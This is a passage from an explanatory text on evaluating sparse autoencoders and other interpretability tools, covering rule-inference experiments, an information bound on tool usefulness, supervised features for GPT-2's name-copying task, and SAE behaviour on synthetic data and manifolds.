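Researchers showed an AI system ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and asked it to work out the rule behind them. They then used the rule it proposed to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

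| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The margins of error are about two percentage points. Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, and relevance patching is a more refined estimate of each field's contribution. When the models' explanations were true, reading them worked best. Otherwise, relevance patching did best, while SAE features were no better than the ten examples alone.

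Looking inside the models helped only modestly. A simple program with no access to the models' internals scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% by taking a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the true rule was a decision tree.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

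Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the set of examples, V is any explanation, and W is the tool's output. The term I is the information that W adds about Y, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool only repeats information already in the examples and explanation, the gain is zero.

The researchers then tested the tools' outputs directly, without an AI system to interpret them. Scores from the two gradient-based methods separated the fields in the rule from the other fields with an AUC above 0.79. Scores from SAE features had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Some SAE scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, whether or not the model's decision depended on it.

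This is close to the distinction between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses, but the test put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. The SAEs came from an existing collection, so they had not been trained on the 720 altered models and may have lacked features for the new rules. The researchers also scored a field by adding up the features whose descriptions mentioned it, so a feature that took part in the decision would not have counted if its description didn't mention the field.

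Models like these could also provide a direct test of forecasting. Suppose a model's rule uses only oversight and logging, while a real-world outcome depends on the user's trust score, which also appears in the input. If a regression on SAE features predicted that outcome well, researchers would know that the model's decision did not use the information behind the forecast.

### Supervised features for a known language task

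Researchers can also study a task that a language model learned by itself, if earlier work has established roughly how the model does it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model detects the repeated name, ignores it and copies the other one.

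They described each sentence by three properties: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then used these labels to calculate a feature for each possible value. For example,

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation overall

Adding the three relevant features to the overall average approximated the activation well. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Anna). They compared the model's next word with the word it produced when they copied in the activation from a sentence containing Anna. In Makelov, Lange and Nanda's 2024 version of the paper, the two words matched more than 80% of the time.

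The researchers used these supervised features as a standard for judging SAEs. An SAE could have different features, as long as removing or adding a few of them allowed an equally precise edit. The researchers also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and positions could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation.

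Standard ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised features. Two newer designs, gated and especially TopK SAEs, came close to them. The 2024 version, which tested only standard SAEs, had a less favourable result. As a control, the researchers tested an SAE with its directions frozen at random values, which did much worse. They did not test directions that could move slightly, the baseline that matched full SAEs at causal editing in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

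The researchers helped the successful SAEs considerably by training them only on sentences of this kind and by setting the TopK SAEs to have three active features, the same number as the supervised description. SAEs trained on general web text were much less useful for editing. In the 2024 version, they did only about as well as SAEs that were trained on the task with their directions frozen at random values. The share-price study used an SAE trained on general text, so it more closely resembles the unsuccessful case.

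The 2024 version also shows how an SAE can miss a variable that the model uses. One of GPT-2's attention heads received information about both names, and removing the information about either one had a similar effect on the answer. But SAEs consistently found features for the name that was the answer and very few for the repeated name. The answer's features were slightly larger, and shrinking them led the SAEs to find more features for the repeated name. An SAE learns features that help rebuild the activation, so it can miss a small feature that affects the model's answer as much as a larger one does.

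Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the three properties themselves and that other descriptions are possible. Their supervised features are therefore a good working standard for this task, but they haven't been proven to be the variables GPT-2 uses.

### From small systems to large models

An SAE can explain 71% of the variance in artificial data and still miss most of the true features. Explaining that much variance in a large language model therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the model's true features, even if the artificial data doesn't resemble the model's. The recovery rate of 7–9% does depend on the details of the artificial data, so SAEs may find a different share of Gemma's features.

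Some evidence suggests that more realistic artificial data can predict how SAEs behave on real models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs detected features well but reconstructed their inputs poorly, as they do on language models. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features a model has and how strongly they are correlated. They also warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

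One such property could be the shape of the features. The artificial data used separate directions, but a model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. An SAE could describe the circle with a few directions that together span it, or with 24 features that each respond to one hour. A probe could read the time from either set. Comparing each feature with a "true" direction would make no sense, because the model's variable is the whole circle.

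In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such continuous shapes, which they call manifolds. They found that SAEs tend to mix the two kinds of description, so the shape is rarely visible in any single feature. They recommend searching for groups of features that belong together. Hindupur and colleagues similarly conclude that no SAE design is likely to be best for every arrangement of concepts. They recommend choosing a design that suits how the model encodes its concepts, but for a large model, that encoding is usually part of what researchers are trying to find out.
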